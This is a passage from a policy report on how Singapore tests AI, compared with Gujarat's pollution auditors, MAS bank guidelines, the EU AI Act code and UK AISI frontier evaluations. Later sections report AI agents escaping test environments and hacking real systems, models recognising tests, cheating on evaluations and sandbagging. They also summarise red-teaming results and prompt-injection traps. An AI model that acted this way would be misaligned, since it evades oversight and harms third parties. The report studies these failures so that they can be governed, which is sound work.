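Whether the payment distorts the result depends on why the deployer wants the test. Changi General Hospital wanted to know whether its doctors could safely stop checking every summary by hand. A flattering report would have left the hospital responsible for errors it did not know about, so it had reason to want an honest tester. But a start-up that needs a clean report to win a contract with the hospital gains from a pass whether or not its product is safe.

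Singapore's voluntary tests have so far included many clients like the hospital. That may change now that MAS has made banks accountable for AI they buy from others. A bank may ask each supplier for an outside test report, and the suppliers will then look for testers who give favourable reports. Compulsory tests would add more clients like these suppliers. The payment problem could therefore be mild while tests are voluntary and become serious once a government attaches consequences to them.

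### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's High Court had ordered a scheme under which certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this scheme.

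They worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 plants in the treatment group and left the other 240 under the existing system. For the treatment group, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward or punish its auditor.
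3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually within weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers'.

The engineers also checked plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, whereas the engineers' measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. A large share of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had simply written down a number that would pass.

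Auditors in the treatment group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules than for clients who had hired them in the usual way. Lack of skill therefore cannot explain most of the false reports, and an accreditation scheme that tested only competence would have passed many of the auditors who wrote them.

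Pollution in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Plants had reason to take an honest report seriously because the regulator could close them or have their water and electricity cut off. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment without the repeat measurements might have achieved much less. Gujarat's auditors were also unusually corrupt, and nobody has found comparable falsification among Singapore's AI testers.

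### A version for AI testers

A Singaporean version could start with the fees that IMDA plans to subsidise. A deployer that wanted the subsidy would pay its share into a fund, and the Foundation would pick a tester at random from the accredited firms qualified for that kind of test. A second firm would repeat a sample of the tests. If the Foundation arranged 50 tests a year at S$40,000 each, repeating one in five would add S$400,000 to a bill of S$2 million. The Foundation could also use the repeat results when deciding whether to renew a firm's accreditation, since they would be better evidence than the firm's own paperwork.

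Such a scheme would face difficulties that Gujarat did not:

- With only five accredited firms, each recognised for certain kinds of test, a lottery might have one or two names in it.
- An engineer can put an instrument in the same chimney twice. Two testers who write their own questions for a chatbot may honestly reach different results, so the second would have to reuse some of the first tester's questions and mark the answers afresh.
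- Testing is voluntary. A deployer that disliked the tester it drew could give up the subsidy and hire its favourite, whereas a plant in Gujarat had to have an audit.

The lottery would work best where someone other than the supplier already requires the report. MAS could, for example, ask banks to accept outside reports on high-risk systems only from testers the supplier did not choose. Banks could still commission their own tests.

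### Britain's roadmap

Britain is also trying to build a market in AI testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. It valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimated that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. Independent third-party firms made up only a small part of the market.

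The department considered accrediting testing firms, as Singapore has since done, but thought this premature when there were few settled standards to judge them against. It preferred to start with a professional certificate or register for individual assessors. It promised a consortium to prepare a code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need and guidance on what information clients should give them. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. The government launched the consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

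A professional body can strike an assessor off its register for signing a false report under pressure from an employer, and the assessor cannot escape this by moving to another firm. Singapore's scheme lacks this advantage, but accredited firms are easier for a small company to find and compare. The two schemes would work well together. Neither changes who pays the tester, and both governments hope testing will become a profitable industry, which gives them a reason to avoid rules that clients or testers would dislike.

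### Telling capture from correction

Industry comments can improve a draft testing guide. After the consultation, IMDA added biased decisions to the risks covered by its starter kit for language-model applications, whereas critics would expect companies to get risks removed.

A longer list could still result from capture, because many of the Foundation's members sell testing and earn more when guidelines recommend more of it. A government that judged a change only by whether it made the guidance stricter would miss this. It should also ask what the company that proposed the change stood to gain, and whether someone with no stake in it could check the reasons for the change.

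Suppose a draft told companies to test every public chatbot with 1,000 questions, and a bank asked IMDA to reduce the number to 300. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer once in 500 questions, the longer test would have about an 86 per cent chance of catching it and the shorter one about 45 per cent. If the bank complained only about the cost and IMDA agreed to the change, IMDA would be making the test much weaker to save companies money. If the bank showed that a better choice of 300 questions caught as many faults as the 1,000, and an independent tester confirmed it, IMDA would be correcting the draft.

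Publishing the drafts would make these judgements possible. IMDA and MAS could list each substantial change, who asked for it, the evidence offered and why officials accepted it, leaving out commercial secrets. The list would be most useful for passing marks, which IMDA leaves to each company. Readers could see whether officials had ever proposed a minimum, such as for leaks of customers' account details, and who had argued against it.

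These choices will soon matter outside Singapore. The international standard that Enterprise Singapore is promoting for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, builds on AI Verify and the starter kit. Experts from other countries will be able to challenge the draft, which is a useful check on anything Singapore's members wrote to suit themselves. Challenging it would be easier if those experts knew which parts companies had asked for.

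## What can be enforced, on banks and on frontier developers

Suppose an outside tester finds that a bank's lending model rejects reliable applicants from one group far more often than from another, and the bank does not act on the report. MAS could discover this in an inspection and press the bank to act. If the client were an online shop whose chatbot misled customers, IMDA could not make the shop act on the report, although another agency might step in after someone was harmed. If the client were a frontier developer selling its model in the European Union, the European Commission could demand the test results, restrict the model and fine the company.

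Companies helped write the methods in all of these cases. The law behind each method determines what the authorities can enforce.

### The MAS guidelines of October 2026

MAS issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They followed a consultation that, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, ran from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. They cover every financial institution and every form of AI, including generative AI and agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. A bank might meet them as follows:

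- **Oversight.** The board decides how much AI risk the bank will accept and names the managers who answer for it.
- **Life cycle.** Staff identify, assess and manage the risks of each system from its design to its retirement.
- **Third-party AI.** The bank manages the risks of AI that other companies supply.
- **Proportion.** The bank spends more effort on the systems that could do more harm.

According to the law firm Bird & Bird (2026), the consultation draft would have a firm rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relied on it. A model that decides on loans would score high on impact and reliance, so the bank would test it in depth and monitor it after launch. A tool that transcribes staff meetings might need little more than an entry in the bank's inventory. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters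 judged the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected firms to need major compliance work.

ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, asked MAS to define "protected attributes" and to give more concrete direction on fairness testing. This suggests that the draft, like Veritas, left banks to choose which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept. If the final guidelines do the same, a supervisor will find it easier to fault a bank for not testing its lending model than for the results of the test.

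The guidelines cover the AI that financial firms use, but criminals could use a frontier model to attack a bank that uses no AI. MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore set up a taskforce on cyber risks from frontier models in July 2026, as Benicia Tan reported in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026).

### Answering for another company's model

Firms wanted a narrower rule on third-party AI than the one they got. ASIFMA proposed limiting it to AI that a firm buys directly. Under this proposal, a bank would not have to assess an AI tool that its call-centre contractor used to summarise calls. ASIFMA also wanted suppliers to remain accountable for whatever they control, and suggested that MAS and the industry discuss how to divide the responsibility. But MAS kept the responsibility with the financial firm, CNA reported.

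ASIFMA reasonably complained that suppliers often change their products without notice and that banks see little of the data behind other companies' models. The draft expected a bank to make up for poor disclosure with extra testing. If a developer updates the model behind a bank's mortgage chatbot overnight, the bank can rerun its 500 test questions and find that the chatbot now gets fees wrong, but testing cannot show the bank what data the developer trained the model on.

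MAS's choice still makes sense for a bank's customers, who deal only with the bank. It also gives banks a reason to negotiate for notice of changes, though a single bank may be too small to get it.

### An extra year for testing

MAS first proposed a 12-month transition for the whole document. In the final version, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities follow a year later.

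ASIFMA had not objected to 12 months if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but had also suggested phasing in the harder parts, including life-cycle management. MAS may have had other reasons for the change, and a sensible one is that a bank must know which AI systems it has before it can decide how thoroughly to test each one. The drawback is that MAS will not fully expect the controls that include testing until almost ten years after it published the FEAT principles. Guidance specific to agents may take longer, since MAS plans to consult on it in 2027.

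Some of ASIFMA's other requests would have loosened the controls. It wanted firms to be free to deploy systems before they finished testing them, if they had already piloted the systems on a small scale. It also argued that complexity should not be a main factor in rating risk, because a simple model can do serious harm and a complicated internal tool very little. Complexity is a poor measure of harm, but it makes a system harder to check, which is a good reason to test more.

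### What MAS can do to a bank

MAS issues documents of very different legal force, which the compliance website AML-CFT sorts by type. Four of them show the range:

| Document | Addressed to | If a firm disregards it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A class of firms, such as all banks | Usually a criminal offence |
| Directive | Usually a single firm | Usually a criminal offence |
| Guidelines | A class of firms | No offence or civil penalty, but MAS may rate the firm as riskier |
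| Circular | Particular firms or the public | No legal effect |

Parliament stated in the Payment Services Act that guidelines are not subsidiary legislation (unofficial copy on LawPlayer). MAS can still put pressure on a firm that ignores them and has explained in other cases how it would do so.

In 2019 MAS said it could require a firm that fell short of its guidelines on individual accountability to fix the deficiency, and could count the failure against the firm and its board (Simmons & Simmons, *MAS clarifies regulatory expectations on IAC Guidelines*, 2019). If the firm was unable or unwilling to do so, MAS would take action that matched the severity of the problem. It could also raise the matter with regulators in other countries where the firm operates.

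MAS can go further when the fault lies with a supplier. According to Baker McKenzie, under MAS's approach to outsourcing, it can tell a bank to change the arrangement, find an alternative or bring the work back in-house. This is MAS's strongest power over a frontier developer, and MAS can use it only through the developer's customers.

MAS can back all this with binding powers. Under section 3 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022 (reproduced by LawPlayer), it can make a recommendation to a financial institution, then issue a direction to put it into effect if it thinks this necessary in the public interest. Contravening a direction is a criminal offence, according to Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?*. So MAS could recommend that the bank in the opening example correct its lending model, and require the correction if the bank refused.

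MAS can also turn a guideline into a rule for all firms. In August 2019 it issued a notice on cyber hygiene that made basic practices from its technology risk guidelines binding, such as installing security updates promptly, and gave firms a year to comply. This is Singapore's clearest example of the approach of cooperating first and legislating later, and it required no new vote in Parliament.

Penalties between a warning and closure make the pressure on banks believable, as the enforcement pyramid would predict. By May 2023, after repeated failures of DBS's digital banking services, MAS had required the bank to hold about S$1.6 billion in extra capital. If shareholders expected a 10 per cent return on that money and the bank earned 3 per cent by keeping it in safe bonds, the requirement would cost about S$112 million a year. In November 2023 MAS also barred DBS from buying new businesses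 or making non-essential changes to its computer systems for six months. The most severe penalty MAS can impose is withdrawing a bank's licence.

DBS's customers noticed the outages within minutes, but people harmed by a biased lending model may never complain, so MAS would have to look for the bias itself. MAS does not publish its assessments of individual banks, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is looking. The guidelines have no enforcement record yet because none of their expectations has taken effect.

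### Deployers outside finance

No agency has comparable authority over AI in the rest of Singapore's economy, where AI Verify, the starter kits and the governance frameworks are voluntary. Businesses that use AI still have to obey the laws that apply to any business.

Some of these laws are strict. Under the Personal Data Protection Act, a larger company that fails to protect customers' data faces a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover in Singapore. In 2019 the data protection regulator fined SingHealth, a group of public hospitals, and its technology supplier a total of S$1 million after hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients. The Health Sciences Authority regulates software that diagnoses disease as a medical device, so the maker of a tool that reads X-rays must satisfy the authority before selling it.

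The incidents that Ng Cher Pong described in October show the limits of these laws. If a company's AI sales agent gave a seller's home address to a stranger, the data protection regulator could ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. The case of the agent that removed someone from a gym's waiting list is harder, because a person commits an offence under the Computer Misuse Act by knowingly causing a computer to gain unauthorised access, and the agent's user had only asked it to book a class. Prosecutors would face the same difficulty with a developer whose experimental agent broke into a Singaporean agency's system against the developer's wishes.

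Voluntary tests could still acquire some legal weight without a new AI law. Data protection law requires reasonable security arrangements, and a company that skipped a free and widely known official test for data leaks would find it harder to argue that its precautions were reasonable. The government could give them more weight by requiring a report from an accredited tester before a ministry or public hospital buys a chatbot.

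The easiest gap to close in the review of safeguards that Tan Kiat How described to Parliament in October would be in reporting. By law, owners of critical computer systems must already tell the Cyber Security Agency when they are attacked, but the same law places no equivalent duty on a developer that learns its agent has broken into another organisation's system.

### The EU's Code of Practice

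The European Union also asked companies to help write the methods, but only after it had passed a law, the AI Act of 2024. From 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

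These duties were as vague as the FEAT principles. A developer has to evaluate its model, but the Act doesn't specify for which dangers or how well. It provided for a code of practice to fill in such details. Almost 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society groups and elsewhere joined the first meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

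Representatives of member companies wrote much of the Veritas method, but they do not draft the text under this arrangement. Industry pressure remained. Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had workshops with the working groups' leaders that other participants did not, and Birhane and colleagues traced how protections for human rights became optional.

The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. A developer that follows it writes a framework for managing risk, assesses dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It also reports a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. But each developer defines its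 own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. Veritas gave banks much the same freedom to set their own standards of fairness.

### Signing and refusing

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had 26 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

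Although Meta refused to sign the code, it still has the same legal duties under the AI Act as the signatories, which it would not have in a purely voluntary scheme. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they meet those duties, while other companies must show it by other means. The Commission warned that companies that did not sign might face more requests for information. It also promised to treat signatories leniently during the first year if they were acting in good faith but had not yet carried out every commitment.

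The AI Act also reduced the risk of deadlock over the code. If the code had not been ready by August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Companies that disliked a draft therefore had to weigh it against the rules the Commission might write. IMDA has no such fallback when a company objects to a test.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

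Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict or recall the model. The largest fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to let it evaluate a model.

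Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which leaves a gap for the older ones.

The first serious test of these powers may come from incidents in 2026. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. The Next Web wrote in October that the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

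Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that its agent escaped during a laboratory test, and the Commission could reply that an agent breaking into other people's computers is operating in the real world. If the developers win that argument, the EU will have only weak powers over the experiments that have most alarmed governments, despite its strong powers over models on sale.

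### What the banks and the EU have in common

Four features separate the methods that companies must take seriously from those they can ignore:

| | Banks under MAS | Other deployers in Singapore | Developers selling in the EU | Developers under Singapore's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on firms that stay out of the drafting | Supervisory expectations from October 2027 | General laws only | AI Act | None specific to frontier models |
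| What the authority controls | The firm's licence | Varies by sector | Access to the EU market | Little beyond the cooperation itself |
| How it gets evidence | Inspections | Mostly after an incident | Documents and its own evaluations | Whatever the developer agrees to share |
| Penalties short of a ban | Directions and extra capital | Fines under laws such as data protection | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover | None specific to frontier models |

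In both finance and the EU, the legal authority came before the joint drafting. MAS had supervised banks for decades when it convened the FEAT committee, and the AI Act was already law when the code's working groups first met. The eight-year progression from FEAT to the guidelines is therefore evidence that cooperation can produce duties when a regulator already has power over the companies. It gives much less reason to expect that cooperation with frontier developers will create that power.

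Enforcement also depends on the size of the market. A developer that left the EU would lose access to about 450 million people, so it has to take seriously the Commission's power to recall models. Singapore's market is too small for a copy of the AI Act to have the same effect.

Singapore could make a smaller requirement binding. The EU's financial supervisors now oversee technology companies on which many banks depend, and in November 2025 they named 19 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Singapore's Parliament took a similar step in 2024, when it voted to give the Cyber Security Agency powers over major cloud and data-centre providers. Parliament could also let MAS require any developer whose models many banks use to give notice of important changes and report serious failures. Few developers would leave a financial centre over this requirement, and MAS would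 get information that ASIFMA's members say they struggle to obtain on their own.

Singapore could also use European law without passing its own. Developers that signed the safety chapter already have to write a risk report for the AI Office on each of their most capable models. The government could ask for a copy under agreements like the one it signed with Anthropic. Singapore could not fine a developer over a worrying report, but MAS could tell banks to stop using the model until the developer fixed the problem.

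## Whether the tests fit the risks of frontier models

If a developer sent Singapore its risk report on a new frontier model, someone in the government would have to judge whether the developer had looked for the right dangers and looked hard enough. Singapore's testers have gained their experience mostly on credit models, chatbots and office agents. Some of that experience carries over to frontier models, but much of it doesn't, because frontier models are tested for a different purpose.

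### A bank's chatbot and a frontier model

| | Mortgage chatbot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrong fees, unequal treatment, leaked account details | Large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control |
| People at risk | The bank's customers | Anyone, including people who never use AI |
| Time to act | Before or after launch | During training and before release |
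| Usual evidence | Error rate on realistic questions | What the model can do in a simulation |

A bank can switch off a chatbot that misquotes fees the same afternoon and refund its customers, but a developer can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once they are published. Some remedies are available only during training. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on one of them, removing hazardous material from the data used to train open models of proteins. The filtering worked and was selective, but its effects might not survive further training. A tester hired by a bank or hospital would arrive too late to influence the choice of training data.

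A bank wants to know how its chatbot usually behaves, so it measures an error rate. Someone assessing a dangerous ability wants to know what the model can do at its best, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts at an attack has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. A tester used to customer-service agents, which would be useless at that success rate, might dismiss the model as harmless.

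A model's failed attempts are also hard to interpret, since the testers may not have given it enough time or the right tools. Some harms have no past record to check a test against. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with years of repayments, but nobody has a set of past cases in which AI permanently escaped human control.

### The Singapore AI Safety Institute's remit

According to the Digital Trust Centre, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's areas of interest initially included safe model design and development. Its technical testing now concentrates on multilingual behaviour and agents. It also studies AI's effects on people, such as emotional dependency and the habit of letting a machine think for them.

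Singapore AISI has tested agents for data leaks with its Korean counterpart, translated safety benchmarks with Japan's, and worked with Canada's on whether automated judges score consistently across languages. These projects suit a small multilingual country and complement the work of larger institutes. They continue IMDA's work on applications, and the institute uses the same software, AI Verify and Moonshot, which it has described extending to meet its needs.

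### Ten languages, two models

The institute's best-known exercise, which tested models' guardrails in ten languages, used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Both have open weights, so the institute needed no developer's permission, but neither was among the most capable models of the time. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The full English set had 699 prompts, and the participating institutes produced more than 6,000 translations. Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot. An automated judge and human reviewers marked whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

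On average, the reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English. The guardrails were weakest against jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, though, English trailed the best of the other languages by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

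The judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Often the model had opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful content, and the judge had counted the answer as safe because of the warning.

Translation also caused errors. Canadian reviewers, who marked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for infringement under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired. Most results also came from a single run and a few reviewers, so small gaps between languages mean little.

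*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the division of labour between Singapore and Kenya. Kenya marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but Singapore chose the tools and led the overall analysis, and Kenya had no recorded right to select models, define measures or repeat the test. However, Singapore published the prompts and measures, so Kenya could rerun the test on any open model. The criticism would apply more strongly to Singapore's own role if a frontier developer ran its own tests and asked the institute only to mark the Malay answers.

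### Agents that leak and agents that fail

In 2025 the same network of institutes moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cyber skills. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Singapore's part tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money elsewhere. The agents used simulated tools, so their mistakes could not hurt anyone.

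The larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These rates were lower than those in the earlier conversation tests, although the models and tasks differed. With 156 tasks, chance can move a rate of 46 per cent by about 8 points either way, so the exercise could not reliably rank languages with similar pass rates.

The pass rates also combine safety with competence. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful request, or if it refused or could not complete a harmless one. In English, agents broke down on about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Seah and colleagues acknowledged that these breakdowns made it hard to predict how safely the agents would behave once they became more capable. An agent that is willing to commit fraud but can't operate the payment tool does no damage, but a more capable version might. A frontier tester therefore has to separate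 what a model is willing to do from what it is able to do.

Automated judges did worse on these tasks than on conversation. One judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. They were usually more lenient than the reviewers, and both missed that a task about moving money out of stolen accounts was malicious.

Singapore's later test with Korea used 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. Singapore AISI reported that agents could mishandle data while completing a task correctly. The finding applies to agents of any capability and supports IMDA's advice to read an agent's logs.

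### The red-teaming challenges

IMDA has also brought people from across the region to attack models directly. The first Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, in November 2024, looked for cultural stereotypes. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an in-person event with 54 experts in fields such as culture and languages, from nine Asian countries. More than 350 people took part in all, according to MDDI, and they tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Their attacks succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

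The second challenge, in January 2026, tested for data leaks. More than 80 people from 14 countries had three hours to extract a hidden phrase from each of seven simulated applications, first built in English and then adapted to a language of their own country. The applications ran on Gemma 3 or on SEA-LION, which a Singaporean research programme adapted from Gemma. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt for four kinds of attack:

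| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect wording that hides the intent | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spelling or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Appeals to politeness, authority or custom | 38% | 26% |
| Requests framed as technical tasks | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concluded that safeguards tuned in English are inadequate for other languages. Two of the four rows clearly support this, one shows almost no difference, and one points the other way. In the most striking case, the same question got the secret out of an application on the first attempt in Khmer but took 58 attempts in English. The applications were deliberately made vulnerable to varying degrees, so the rates are little evidence about commercial products.

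Both challenges found faults that English-speaking specialists would probably have missed. However, a leaked phrase is much less serious than a successful attack on a power grid, and none of the participants had to judge whether a model could carry one out.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has worked on the most serious risks mainly by bringing scientists together. In 2025 it hosted a conference that produced a list of research priorities, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing. IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing.

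The document covers how to assess risk, how to design systems that do what their makers intend and verify that they do, and how to monitor and control them once they are running. This is much broader than testing finished applications. Singapore AISI says the 2026 edition takes account of growing misuse and incidents, and comes with a companion report on managing risks from autonomous agents.

The Singapore Consensus sets out which questions researchers should answer, so a government could not use it to test whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. Still, getting American and Chinese scientists to agree on a text is difficult, and Singapore is one of the few places that could have hosted the attempt.

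### Britain's hardest simulated network

A test that UK AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows how different a frontier evaluation can be. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. UK AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

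The new range, Zero Energy, imitates a company with much stronger security. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its builders planted no deliberate way in. They spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models, listed here from oldest to newest:

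| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent in these conditions, which favoured the models. UK AISI switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the newest model a head start. The test therefore measured the models' ability without the safeguards that an attacker using the public version would first have to get past.

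The institute said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines that level as the ability, without human help, to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This threshold can't be expressed as an acceptable error rate, which IMDA advises companies to set for chatbots. Someone has to decide who may use a model above the threshold, for what purposes and with what safeguards.

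The test also went out of date on its first use. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The newest model breaks in every time, so Zero Energy can still show that a successor is faster or cheaper, but not that it can do something new. IMDA took about six months to turn the draft of its first starter kit into version 1.0, which is quick for official guidance but may be too slow for frontier tests.

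### When a model recognises a test

A mortgage chatbot is unlikely to behave differently during a test, but more capable models sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being tested. If they behave better as a result, the test overstates their safety.

In Singapore's agent exercise, agents sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English alone. Asked to invent a false identity for an official application, one agent complied, while noting that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. It behaved worse because the setting looked fake. Seah and colleagues recommended more realistic tasks and tools, but acknowledged that crude simulated tools had given away only some of the tests.

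Realistic tests are harder to make for more capable models. In April 2026 UK AISI described an agent it had placed in a sealed test environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Models can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

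When a model can recognise a test, better results are hard to interpret. In a cyber test that July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when UK AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but also mentioned more often that they were in a test. They may be safer, or they may have recognised the replay. The incident also showed that a frontier test can itself affect real people, a danger that testers of a hospital's summaries never face. In October UK AISI described security changes to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

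### What carries over

Multilingual testing is Singapore's most useful contribution to frontier safety. The British result shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, and Singapore's tests show that safeguards sometimes fail more easily outside English. If a model refused 99 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack in English and 90 per cent in Khmer, an attacker could write in Khmer and translate the answers. The average across languages would look reassuring, but an attacker could choose the language with the weakest safeguards. According to Lee, IMDA's June 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers how safely models operate across languages, so the two may already be planning such tests.

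Experience in reading agents' logs also carries over to testing frontier models. An institute that checked only whether a model had broken into a network could mistake cheating for skill. Testers who have learned to spot a refund agent splitting one payment into two have practised the same kind of checking on a smaller scale. UK AISI has released a tool, Transect, to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

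The practice of involving subject experts also applies to frontier models, though the experts needed are different. Doctors at Changi General Hospital decided which mistakes in a colonoscopy summary mattered. Security specialists did the equivalent job for Zero Energy, and a test of biological risks would need virologists. Singapore has such experts in its universities, hospitals and cyber agency, but few of the companies in its AI consortia employ them.

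### What Singapore would have to build

Singapore's programmes have produced neither a hardened cyber range nor a test of biological capabilities. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, across fields including cyber, chemistry and biology. A new team in Singapore would need specialists, secure computers and a budget to replace its tests every few months. It would also need access to unreleased versions of models, including versions without safeguards, and developers do not have to provide that access.

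Evaluators of frontier models would have to learn how to draw out a model's full ability. The 2025 cyber exercise shows how quickly such lessons become outdated. Its two open models gained almost nothing from a budget of more than a million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so an evaluator could reasonably have set the limit there to save money. By mid-2026, UK AISI had found that raising the limits on computing changed agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A team that kept the old limit would have underestimated the newer models.

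Singapore does not need to duplicate all of this. The British institute could measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, Singapore's could test whether the safeguards hold in a dozen Asian languages, and each could publish its part. This would use the skills Singapore has, but its government would still need a few specialists who could judge whether the British tests were sound.

### How to find out whether the skills transfer

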